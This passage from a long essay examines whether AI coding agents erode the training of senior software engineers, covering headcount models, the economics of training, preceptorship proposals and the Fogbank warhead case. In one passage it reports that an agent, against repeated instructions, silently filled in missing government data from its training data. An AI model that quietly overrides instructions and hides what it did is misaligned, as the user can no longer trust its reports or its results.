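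By the time the shortage of seniors is obvious, the firm cannot fix it quickly. If it started hiring ten juniors a year again after year five, the number of seniors would keep falling until it reached about 30 in year 13, because new juniors take years to reach the top grade. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026), an essay based on other people's research, explains why managers might let this happen. They can count the savings from a hiring freeze in the same quarter, but a lack of experienced engineers five years later is hard to trace to that one decision.

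If this firm instead cut its junior hiring by 40%, close to Raymond and Dillon's estimate of Copilot's effect on junior software engineers, it would still have about 35 seniors after ten years and would eventually settle at about 24. Murphy's figure of five years therefore looks too short, at least for seniors. The industry would run short of seniors even more slowly than one firm, since many engineers who leave one firm join another.

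The model assumes that managers never react. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, lets firms adjust their hiring. When AI makes everyone more productive, firms in the paper freeze junior hiring for a time and end up with proportionally more mid-level staff, but they eventually return to their old ratio of juniors to seniors, sometimes after several swings. When AI instead helps people learn faster, that ratio falls permanently. The hiring freezes of recent years might therefore be temporary, though swings in hiring would still leave gaps between generations of engineers.

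### Hiring seniors from elsewhere

The firm in the model could keep 40 seniors by hiring about 15 from other firms over the ten years. Some of those hires would leave, so about 12 of the 40 would be outsiders at the end. The outsiders would arrive without any firm-specific knowledge and would have to learn it from the other 28, whose attention the firm's agents also need.

Outside hiring also works only if other firms train people despite the risk of losing them to rivals, a problem economists associate with Gary Becker. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, describes the usual solution, in which juniors' work pays for their training. A law firm, for example, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. If AI does the review, that income no longer pays for the training.

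AI can also make a trained person more valuable, which gives firms more reason to train. Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that it is "a race between the two". In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) calculated that apprenticeships remain at least as profitable as before whenever a trained person working with AI produces more than about 2.72 times (Euler's number) the value of what AI produces alone. If AI alone produced work worth $100,000 a year, a trained engineer using it would have to produce more than about $272,000. Below that level firms shorten the training, and further advances in AI could end it. Nobody has shown whether software engineering is above or below that level.

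Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, found that automating novices' work can do damage even if just as many novices have jobs. In his model, novices pick up tacit knowledge from the expert they work beside. Automation raises output at once, but the best experts need fewer novices, so some novices learn from worse experts and later become worse teachers themselves. Novices would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skills. They can offer only their labor, which automation has made less valuable. The result reverses if AI saves the best experts enough time to take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence suggests this is not happening, although no study has yet followed where the displaced novices went.

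### The premises of the argument

The argument depends on junior work being the only good way to produce seniors, which is plausible but which nobody has established. Allan cites an experiment in which junior engineers who used AI scored 17% lower on a test of mastery, but one test cannot show what happens over a career. Unmitigated Risk suggests that learners could practice on realistic outages they ask an AI to make up. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) considers whether beginners could build judgment by correcting AI's work, but leaves open whether firms would redesign jobs that way.

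The argument also depends on firms keeping junior hiring low for many years. So far most have reduced it but not stopped it, and a partial cut does damage slowly.

The weakest premise is that checking AI's work will still take senior engineers when the shortage arrives. In the model, the firm keeps most of its seniors for ten years, so AI would have to keep needing expert human supervision for at least that long. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and people stepped in a third less often. People may just have been checking less, even if the work needed as much checking as before, but the trend makes a confident forecast about supervision in the mid-2030s hard to defend.

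A hiring freeze is risky even for a firm that doubts this premise. A firm that keeps hiring juniors will have wasted some years of salaries if AI turns out not to need supervisors. But a firm that stops hiring may not find out that AI still needs supervisors until its seniors are already leaving, and new juniors would need years to replace them.

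## The view that senior engineers and AI can carry the knowledge

Some people who build coding agents think a firm can train far fewer engineers and still control its systems. They expect a few senior engineers to direct many agents, while the agents keep track of the details that a larger staff used to remember.

The Decoder reported a remark by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about greater "returns on intuition". In June 2026, he said on the podcast Odd Lots that some of his colleagues no longer program and instead instruct many Claude Code agents, according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. He had planned to hire both engineers and legal scholars for a new team on AI and the rule of law, but is hiring only the scholars because Claude can do much of the engineering they need. On The Ezra Klein Show, in *How Fast Will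 A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?*, he said that senior people with good taste were becoming more valuable and that the value of junior people was "more dubious".

Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that "coding is practically solved" and that the job title "software engineer" will start to disappear.

Clark described a "barbell" pattern of hiring, with more experienced people at one end and some beginners who grew up with AI tools at the other, and he asked how firms could keep up early-career hiring. He does not say that Anthropic can do without young engineers, so the claim that a firm could go for many years without training anyone is stronger than his.

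That claim is most persuasive when AI is compared with what firms have now. Engineers already leave, documents go out of date, and nobody understands the whole of a large system. An agent that can read all the code and records may have more information about an old system than the engineers who remain. The State of AI describes a case at Anthropic in April 2026, when an engineer set Claude to work on a stubborn type of error. Working alone, Claude made over 800 repairs, after which the errors were about a thousand times rarer. The engineer estimated that the same job would have taken a person four years, partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar detail in their heads.

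### How much expertise adds

Clark thinks experience is becoming more valuable because agents need direction. He said a safety researcher can get good work from nine Claude agents by giving each a different research area, but agents without such directions tend to produce formulaic research.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tested this idea on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the person seemed at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from Claude, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's.

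Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the person had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 15% for experts and 4% for novices. These comparisons adjust for the type and value of the work, its subject, the month, and whether the person worked in software.

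Anthropic judged both a person's expertise and the session's result from the same transcript, so some people may have looked expert because their session went well. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterward. The study is good evidence that expertise helps people finish tasks with an agent, but it cannot show whether experts with agents keep a system in good order for years.

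Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a firm might manage with fewer of its best engineers. But it would still need people who reach the intermediate level. Anthropic measured expertise separately for each task, and its example of an expert was someone with deep knowledge of a particular codebase, so some of the expertise it measured was specific to one firm.

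### An adviser that does not resign

An agent can answer questions about a codebase at any hour and will not take what it has learned to a rival. It can also search a firm's code, old tickets and messages together, while a person first has to work out which to open.

Some engineers already ask agents before they ask colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that several teams had held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main channel for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other staffed channel that was getting those questions instead.

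Most of these questions were about getting something to work, and OpenAI's staff say agents are especially good at that. Explaining why someone built a system a particular way is harder if nobody wrote down the reason. On Odd Lots, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, said that some of the most important information for office work is colleagues' tacit knowledge. Firms have to draw it out, and employees need a reason to share it. One of the hosts pointed out that such information may be all that keeps some people employed.

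An agent can also give a wrong answer that looks right. McCrory once asked Claude to collect data from several government sources for an analysis. It could not get the pre-2019 figures, so it filled them in from its training data, although he had repeatedly told it not to, and did not tell him. He said someone without the tacit knowledge to notice that the results looked odd might have missed the problem. A firm whose agents advise only beginners would have fewer people likely to notice such errors.

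Although an agent cannot resign, a firm can lose access to it. AI companies retire old models, and governments can restrict new ones. When Odd Lots recorded the interview on June 17, 2026, the US administration had security concerns about Anthropic's newest models, and the hosts did not know when Americans would be able to use them. Labs can also face restrictions on models they make themselves. In August, OpenAI limited its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities.

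How much knowledge a firm loses when it can no longer use a model depends on where it kept that knowledge. Usually an agent learns about a firm's systems by reading its files in each session, and the firm can give those files to another model. Engineers would still have to find out which tasks they could trust the new model with. A firm that trained a custom model on its own data could lose more, because some of what it knows may exist in usable form only inside that model. The loss would be worst at a firm where nobody can work without an agent. It would still have its records, but in an outage that customers expect to be fixed in an hour, its staff might need weeks to understand them.

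### Turning unwritten knowledge into records

Agents also give engineers a reason to write things down. A new colleague can pick up a team's habits by watching, but an agent needs instructions, so teams write files of project rules that the agent reads when it starts work. Agents' work also produces plans, tests and session logs, so some knowledge that used to stay in people's heads ends up in the firm's records.

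AI can then organize those records. Anthropic had Claude list the main decisions in each session it studied and identify who made them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. A firm could search its own logs in the same way to find out who chose a particular setting, just as it can use AI to recover the logic of old code. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic also collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from a month of work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a map of 542 kinds of work, which few firms would pay people to make by hand.

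A log records what someone did better than why they did it. In a typical Claude Code session, the person writes only about four messages. Suppose the engineer at the online shop had used an agent to set up the special route for the bank's payments. She might have typed only that this bank's traffic should go through the old server. The log would contain the instruction and the change, but not the agreement with the bank. If the shop had told its agents to ask for the reason behind every unusual change, she could have answered in ten seconds, and engineers could have found her answer four years later. This is an advantage over the old way of working, but only for firms that require their agents to ask.

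Even then, engineers can record only what they can put into words. Logs may capture some of the rest indirectly, since they contain many cases in which a senior engineer rejected an agent's proposal. It is unclear whether a model trained on such cases would acquire the engineer's judgment.

People will also read very little of what agents record. IT之家 says that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, of which people review about 50. These systems look for dangerous behavior, so the figures don't directly measure how well engineers understand their code. But a firm that relies on logs to preserve its knowledge will need AI to search them, and will have to trust the search.

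### The comparison with compilers

Early programmers wrote in assembly language, giving the machine instructions almost one at a time. Compilers later let them write in languages closer to mathematics and English, and most engineers stopped reading the machine code underneath. Nobody thinks a Python team has lost control of its system because its members don't read machine code. On this argument, engineers are now moving up another level, from code to plain-language requests, and will soon have as little reason to read code as they now have to read machine code.

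Anthropic's study offers some support for this view. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. A coding background mattered much less than understanding the task.

But compilers deserve trust for reasons that do not apply to agents. A programming language's specification defines what each statement means, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning. An engineer who reads the source code knows what the program will do without checking the compiler's output, apart from rare compiler bugs. A request in English is much less precise. If an engineer asks for a program that refuses payments larger than a customer's balance, the agent has to decide whether a deposit that has not yet cleared counts toward the balance.

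Compilers are also deterministic, meaning that the same compiler with the same settings and source code produces the same program. An agent given the same request twice may write two programs that behave differently in unusual cases. Making agents deterministic would not solve the problem, because an agent that always treated uncleared deposits the same way would still be making a choice the engineer had not made.

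A firm can throw away a compiled program because it keeps the source code and can compile it again. It has to keep the code that agents write, because the requests that led to it are scattered across hundreds of sessions, and running them again would not reproduce the system. That code is the only complete statement of what the system does, so the firm still needs someone or something that can understand it.

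Supporters can answer that engineers could write precise specifications and have computers check each agent's code against them with tests or mathematical proofs. This would restore much of the guarantee that compilers give, and it suits code better than most other work. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, the programmer Willison notes that code either works or doesn't, apart from a few hidden bugs. He can now produce 10,000 lines in a day, and asks how to get from "most of it works" to all of it. But a specification would help only with requirements that someone knew to include, so the online shop's would have to mention the bank's rule.

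### Will AI improve before the seniors leave?

For this view to be right, agents only have to become good enough before a firm runs short of senior engineers, and they are improving quickly.

OpenAI published a second report on research acceleration in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

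On the two-to-four-hour tasks, agents succeeded about three times for every ten failures in March and between eight and nine times in October. If that ratio kept nearly tripling every seven months, agents would complete 99% of such tasks unaided by about mid-2029. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over. If better choices by researchers account for half of the growth, the date would be early 2032. Progress could also slow, or speed up as AI does more of the work of improving AI.

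Anthropic reported a similarly steep rise in the share of its AI research and development led by Claude, from less than 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August, according to IT之家. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thought AI help probably explained most of the speedup. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to a summary by Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important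 parts of training without human help.

Agents are weakest where success is hard to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how agents fell short when researchers gave them the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars to investigate them. In case studies of research software reported by The Decoder, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers also complained to the company about agents' research judgment, though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

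Faster agents can also create new work for people who understand a firm's systems. Clark said that Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code in 2026 as they had from 2021 through 2024. The extra code broke the system for adding changes to the codebase, and engineers had to repair it.

### What a lab would need before it could stop training seniors

A lab could do without new senior engineers only if its agents could find and fix unfamiliar failures in the systems its customers use, and if it could catch the agents' mistakes without relying on an experienced person to notice that something looks odd. The 25% success rate on code that runs models for users is far below what this would require, though it could change quickly.

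The lab would have several years to reach that point. In the headcount model, a firm that stopped all hiring now would have almost as many seniors in 2031 as it has today. If the OpenAI trend continued, agents would complete nearly all two-to-four-hour research tasks before then. Completing short tasks is much easier than running a large system for years, but the shortage may not arrive before AI can fill the gap.

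The lab has much less time to record the reasons behind its systems. Some senior engineers leave every year, and better agents in 2031 will not be able to ask someone who left in 2027. A lab that plans to rely on AI would have to start recording those reasons now. It would also need a second model that can use the records, in case it loses access to the first.

The labs would still need some senior engineers if they met their own targets. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Clark has put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even if that happens, someone may still have to approve what the AI does. The Rundown AI describes Claude finding the fault in a broken pipeline at Anthropic, repairing it, testing the repair, and then asking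 an engineer whether to deploy it. That engineer has to know the system well enough to recognize when a repair should be rejected.

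## The view that firms should keep hiring juniors and train them differently

The engineer who decides whether to deploy Claude's repair had to learn the pipeline somehow. People who hold the third view want firms to teach juniors such things deliberately. Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman propose a way to do this in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*. Russinovich is chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Hanselman is a Microsoft vice president responsible for its developer community.

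They think agents give senior engineers an "AI boost" and early-career engineers an "AI drag". One example of the boost is a preview of a new Office agent that seven Microsoft engineers, working part-time, built in ten weeks. AI wrote 98% of its more than 110,000 lines of code.

The drag comes from mistakes that a beginner would not recognize. In one of their examples, a program kept crashing because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The agent added a short pause to the code, which could hide the crash during testing but left the fault in place. A junior who saw the tests pass might have accepted the change. The agent withdrew its explanation when the engineer challenged it, but agents also give up correct explanations when challenged, so a junior cannot find the right answer just by pushing back.

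These differences give firms a reason to hire seniors and automate what juniors do. Russinovich and Hanselman want firms to keep hiring juniors anyway, accept that they will reduce a team's output at first, and make their growth an explicit goal. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes their article as a peer-reviewed opinion piece. As evidence that juniors slow their teams down, the article gives examples but does not measure the size of the effect.

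### Whether juniors still pay their way

Some engineering managers think juniors add to a team's output from the start. In *The Kids Are Really Alright* (2026), Francisco Trindade, vice president of engineering at the marketing software company Braze, describes a feature that customers had requested for years but that was never important enough for anyone to build. An intern took it on, talked to the product manager, wrote the design and built it with help from AI and the team. Trindade thinks every team has work like this, too minor for a senior engineer's time but needing too much judgment to leave to an agent. He also thinks training juniors now takes less of seniors' time, because AI can explain the basics that seniors used to explain.

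The argument in *The Kids Are Alright* (Trindade, 2026) depends on what managers ask juniors to do. If a senior engineer designs a change, breaks it into steps and gives a junior one step to pass on to an AI tool, the junior adds almost nothing. Trindade's example of a better task is adding a way for customers to export their billing history. The junior has to work out what belongs in the export and how fast it must run for a customer with ten years of records.

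Trindade once joined a company that hired only senior engineers because it feared juniors would break a complex system. Managers struggled to get simple tasks done because all the engineers felt above such work. The company later started an internship program, and a few years later some former interns were outperforming people it had hired as seniors. This is one manager's recollection, and the interns who stayed long enough for him to compare were probably the better ones.

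Shopify, which makes software for online shops, hires interns on a much larger scale. It expanded its internship program from about 100 people a year to over 1,000, according to CoderPad's *In the AI Era, Shopify Is Investing in Junior Engineers*. In Shopify's *Zero Experience, Infinite Leverage*, its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, describes an intern who deleted six lines of code and saved the company about $600,000 a year. Spread over 1,000 interns, that is $600 each, so the example shows what one intern can do but doesn't show that the program pays for itself.

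Juniors are also cheaper and easier to find than seniors. In *A proposal*, Seldo (2026) cites a figure that 71% of the growth in software job advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026 was for senior engineers, most of whom already have jobs.

The managers and the Microsoft executives may both be right, because they describe different work. An intern can build a small, self-contained feature and be worth the cost within a summer. A junior fixing a race condition in an old payment system will probably take up a senior's time for months.

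### How the training would work

Russinovich and Hanselman propose preceptorship, a set period in which a senior engineer's job includes training juniors on real work. They borrowed the idea from nursing, according to the engineering-management site LeadDev. Each preceptor would take three to five juniors for at least a year, whereas software teams have commonly had about ten juniors for each lead. In one extension of Ide's model, an expert with fewer novices may teach each of them better, which gives some theoretical support for smaller groups.

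Preceptorship would need few people. The firm in the headcount model, with 40 seniors and ten new juniors a year, would need two to four preceptors, but they would be among the people it needs to check its agents' work.

The proposal has no detailed curriculum, but it fits well with ideas from other firms. A junior's training at the online shop might go like this.

1. **He tries the problem without AI.** Some customers report that the shop has charged them twice. The junior reads the code and the logs, and writes down what he thinks the cause is before he asks an agent. McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI* calls this the "answer key" model: the employee makes an attempt, compares it with the AI's answer, and discusses the differences with a manager. He need not do everything by hand. In Ide's model, automating tasks that teach novices nothing does not slow the passing on of knowledge,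 so an agent can still do the reformatting and the repetitive code.

2. **He works with an agent that asks questions first.** Russinovich and Hanselman want coding tools to have a mode for early-career engineers that questions them before it writes any code, and keeps track of what they find hard. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) objects that students want answers, so a commercial product that withheld them would lose its users. A firm can choose the setting for its own juniors, although a junior in a hurry could still use another tool.

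3. **The preceptor reviews his reasoning as well as his code.** She reads his conversations with the agent and sees which suggestions he accepted and why. If he had fixed the double charges by adding a pause, the code alone would not tell her whether he understood the risk. She also explains her own judgments aloud, including those she would normally make without comment. One drawback is that a junior who knows she will read everything may stop asking the agent the basic questions he is embarrassed about.

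4. **He takes incident duty with a senior engineer.** Russinovich and Hanselman want juniors to learn how to debug and run systems, and shared duty is a natural way to do it. At first he watches. Later he states his own theory of each failure before she gives hers, and eventually he leads while she stands by. Serious outages are rare, and during one she may have to take over, so the team would also rehearse old ones. Bank of America already uses simulations to give its new bankers experience that they used to get from routine work.

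5. **He records design decisions.** When he finds the setting that sends one bank's payments through the old server, he asks why it exists and writes down the bank's rule. For each change he makes himself, he notes the reason and the options he rejected. The preceptor corrects these notes, which shows her what he has misunderstood and leaves the firm with a record.

Shopify has tried to make this kind of learning possible on a large scale. Its coding agent, River, works only in public Slack channels, so an intern can read how the chief executive or an engineer on another team works through a problem. Shopify compares the result to a *Lehrwerkstatt*, a German teaching workshop in which apprentices learn by being near the work. In two months, the share of River's proposed code changes that staff accepted rose from 36% to 77%. Thawar says employees noticed where River got stuck and wrote down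 the information it needed, and he attributes almost none of the increase to a better AI model. The increase is good evidence that the firm recorded useful knowledge, but it does not show that interns absorbed it. Thawar warns that interns have to read the threads, ask questions and try the techniques.

### Results so far

Preceptorship for software engineers is still a proposal, and Russinovich and Hanselman report no trial of it. The large internship programs have published figures, mostly on their size and what interns built. In *Help build the future* (Russell, Knecht and Cheong), the internet company Cloudflare announced a goal of hiring as many as 1,111 interns during 2026. According to Cloudflare's *One year later* (2026), more than 750 interns had released products across 48 teams by October. These figures don't show how many of the interns will be able to run Cloudflare's systems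 in five years.

Shopify hires a good number of its interns permanently. Thawar says he learns almost everything about a candidate from four months of real work, but only some things from eight hours of interviews. The company also tests people with AI banned, with AI optional, and on problems too big to finish without AI. He admits that nobody in the industry knows whether people who do well on these tests will perform well over a year or two.

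Better evidence supports parts of the training. In an experiment that McKinsey describes, first-year medical students spent five days answering case questions written by AI and getting automated feedback. They did better than second-year students on the diagnoses they had practiced, including two weeks later. But the students practiced a narrow set of diagnoses, while an engineer has to learn a system that keeps changing. AI help that gives people the answer may also leave them with less lasting skill.

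Ide cites a study that used office closures and later return-to-office rules at a large US company to see how sitting near experienced colleagues affected younger software engineers. Those who sat nearby got more feedback and later wrote better code, but they were also more likely to leave for better jobs. The study therefore supports both the case for preceptorship and the main reason a firm might refuse to pay for it.

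### Who should pay for training

Gary Becker analyzed the poaching problem in *Human Capital* (1964) by separating training in general skills from training in firm-specific ones. In a competitive job market, rivals will offer an engineer with new general skills what she is now worth, so the firm that trained her must match their offers or lose her, and it cannot recover its costs either way. Becker concluded that trainees would have to pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. Rivals will not pay extra for firm-specific skills, so a firm can recover the cost of teaching them as long as the trainee stays.

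Preceptorship teaches both general and firm-specific skills. A junior at the online shop learns to recognize a race condition, a skill any software firm would value, and also learns why one bank's payments go through an old server, which is useful only at that shop. McKinsey answers the poaching objection by arguing that judgment built on a firm's own cases is partly specific to that firm and harder to take to another employer than a certificate. This is only partly convincing, because Russinovich and Hanselman most want to teach juniors to direct and check AI, which is a general skill. McKinsey also notes that the employees who use AI most are the most likely to leave.

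Experienced engineers hired from outside also have to learn a firm's systems, which Trindade estimates takes six months. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that bought Copilot cut external hiring of experienced software engineers but not internal hiring.

Whether a firm recovers the cost of training a junior depends heavily on how long he stays. Suppose, for illustration, that the training costs $100,000 after subtracting the value of the work he does. Once trained, he is worth $50,000 a year more to the firm than it pays him, for up to five years if he stays. If 20% of trained engineers leave each year, the chance that he is still there is 80% after one year, 64% after two and 33% after five. The firm can expect about 2.7 years of returns, worth $134,000. If 40% leave each year, it can expect only about 1.4 years, worth $69,000, which is less than the training cost.

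| Trained engineers leaving each year | Expected return | Result if training costs $100,000 | Result if training costs $160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $184,000 | Gain of $84,000 | Gain of $24,000 |
| 20% | $134,000 | Gain of $34,000 | Loss of $26,000 |
| 30% | $97,000 | Loss of $3,000 | Loss of $63,000 |
| 40% | $69,000 | Loss of $31,000 | Loss of $91,000 |

At a cost of $100,000, the firm breaks even when about 29% of trained engineers leave each year. If the training were entirely general and rivals bid freely, the engineer's pay would rise until the firm's $50,000 return disappeared. The example therefore assumes that some of what he learned is specific to the firm, or that changing jobs is enough trouble that he stays for less than he could earn elsewhere.

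### How AI changes the sum

The last column of the table shows what happens when AI takes over the routine work that used to help pay for training. Suppose the junior's salary and his preceptor's time come to $250,000 over the training period. If he does $150,000 worth of useful work, his training costs the firm $100,000. If an agent can now do $60,000 of that work almost for free, his training costs the firm $160,000. The firm then breaks even only if fewer than about 15% of trained engineers leave each year.

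AI may also raise the return on training. At a 20% departure rate, a trained engineer would have to be worth about $60,000 a year more than his pay, up from $50,000, to cover the higher cost. Garicano and Rayo's threshold of about 2.72 applies to this trade-off between less valuable beginners and more valuable experts. But rival firms have AI too, and if it makes the engineer more valuable everywhere, some of the gain will go into his pay instead of to the firm that trained him.

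In their model, a trainee cannot commit to staying once he has learned everything, so the expert teaches him gradually and the trainee stays to learn the rest. AI weakens this arrangement. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) uses the example of junior lawyers who start on more advanced work because AI does the menial tasks. They bill more at first, but they finish training sooner, so the firm has less time to profit from them. A good preceptorship might have the same effect, because a firm that teaches quickly and openly gives up one of its ways of keeping people.

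In Ide's model, novices cannot pay to work with the best experts because wages cannot fall below zero. Junior software engineers in the United States earn far more than zero, so they could in principle accept lower pay for better training. In the example, a pay cut of $60,000 over the training period would cancel out the effect of AI. This might be fair to an engineer who expects a long career, but it would favor people whose families can support them.

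Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, identify a problem that would remain even if every junior could strike such a deal. In their model, workers build skills by doing tasks, and those skills are useful throughout an industry. A firm that automates beginners' tasks slightly reduces what everyone in the industry learns, but is too small to notice the effect. AI also helps experienced managers develop new products, which creates new tasks for beginners. When people can learn a lot on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, beginners have plenty to learn from, and cheaper AI makes everyone better off. In the other, firms automate most beginners' work, and cheaper AI pushes learning toward zero.

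Firms' profits are about the same in both states, and workers bear nearly all of the loss. If software works like this, managers could not tell from their accounts that the industry was heading toward the worse state. The model shows how such a trap could arise but does not estimate whether software is in one.

### Ways to share the cost

Firms can use contracts to keep the engineers they train. One option is to pay them more if they stay. In the example, a bonus of $10,000 a year reduces the firm's return to $40,000 a year. If 40% of engineers were leaving, the bonus would have to cut departures to about 22% for the firm to break even. Alternatively, juniors could agree to work at lower pay for an extended period after training. According to Kellogg Insight, this puts the cost on the trainees. It would also tie them to a firm that might treat them badly or be a poor fit, and strong candidates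 could choose an employer that did not ask for it.

**Shared schemes.** Silicon Continent suggests that competitors form consortia and split the cost and benefits of training. Training that loses money for one firm can still be worthwhile for the industry, because engineers who leave take their general skills to other firms. Brookings calls the shortage a coordination failure that no firm can solve alone. A voluntary consortium has the same problem, because firms outside it can still hire the engineers it trains. Governments can make firms contribute by charging a levy. Large employers in the United Kingdom pay 0.5% of their payroll and can use the money for apprenticeships, though some of it will go to training they would have done anyway.

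**Subsidies.** Singapore's SkillsFuture program refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. In the example, $31,000 per junior would bring a firm with 40% departures back to breaking even. But the training is hard to certify, because an official can count juniors and hours but cannot easily check whether a junior has picked up knowledge that nobody can write down. A firm could take the money, give its juniors an AI tool and leave them alone. Ide therefore suggests subsidizing junior jobs that come with good mentors, as well as training modeled on medical residencies, though somebody would still have to judge which mentors are good.

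**Taxes on automation.** Ide also lists taxes or limits on some uses of tools that automate entry-level work. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that a tax on all AI could backfire by discouraging firms from using AI to create new work for beginners. Their ideal policy taxes the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizes spending on new ones at the same rate. This would be hard to apply to a software firm, where one engineer may use the same agent to fix bugs a junior would have fixed and to start a new product.

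Rayo told Kellogg Insight that universities could teach students enough general principles for them to be worth more than AI alone on their first day. This would reduce employers' costs without tying anyone to a firm. But students have to reach a higher level as AI improves, and a student who begins a four-year degree now is preparing for the tools of 2030. Universities also cannot teach how a particular firm's systems work.

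## Does lost knowledge do lasting damage? Aircraft, submarines and nuclear weapons

A firm deciding whether to pay for preceptorship needs some idea of what it would lose by not doing so. Software firms cut junior hiring too recently for anyone to have measured that loss. Aircraft makers, shipyards and weapons plants lost skills decades ago, and auditors and economists have since worked out what the losses cost. Most of these industries recovered, but slowly and expensively, often with help from people elsewhere who had kept the skills.

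### A warhead material that nobody could make

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the United States' nuclear weapons, began a program to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The program needed new supplies of Fogbank, a material whose composition is secret and which NNSA had last made in the 1980s. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. NNSA had also dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant for test batches.

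NNSA knew from the start that making Fogbank again was one of the program's biggest risks. It planned to open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider a substitute material. The schedule was unrealistic, and the factory opened about a year late after a dispute with the contractor over safety rules. NNSA stopped work in the pilot plant in 2003 to spend the money on other weapons, and restarted it in 2004. It dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA had warned in a review of an earlier refurbishment that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

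In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It made the material an emergency priority for its laboratories and factories, but still finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. The overrun was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the idle assembly plant ready. In those years NNSA estimated the cost of the whole W76 program at between $2.1 billion and $6.2 billion, so the overrun was between 1% and 3% of the total.

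Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the cause in the laboratory's Nuclear Weapons Journal in 2009. The original purification process had left behind an impurity that slightly altered the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that alteration. The first makers did not know this, so they had never recorded or controlled the impurity. The new factory removed more of it, which made the Fogbank worse. Once the new team understood the problem, it worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

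A retired engineer could not have warned the new team about the impurity, but could have shown them a process that worked. The online shop's payment rule would have been easier to save, because one engineer knew it and could have written it down. The Fogbank team came to understand the material better than its first makers had, so the loss did no lasting damage to the knowledge itself.

NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any complex new production line is difficult and that retirements had made this one harder. The Center argued separately that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that NNSA only had to give Fogbank some emphasis to get it back. Both groups had a stake in the argument, since supporters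 of new warheads were citing Fogbank as evidence that the old ones could not be maintained.

The dates partly support them. The factory opened in about March 2006, and NNSA said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, so relearning took roughly the two years that NNSA had allowed. GAO points out that the factory opened a year late, which matches the warhead's delay almost exactly. Losing the knowledge created about two years of work, and poor planning meant that work finished too late to meet the deadline.

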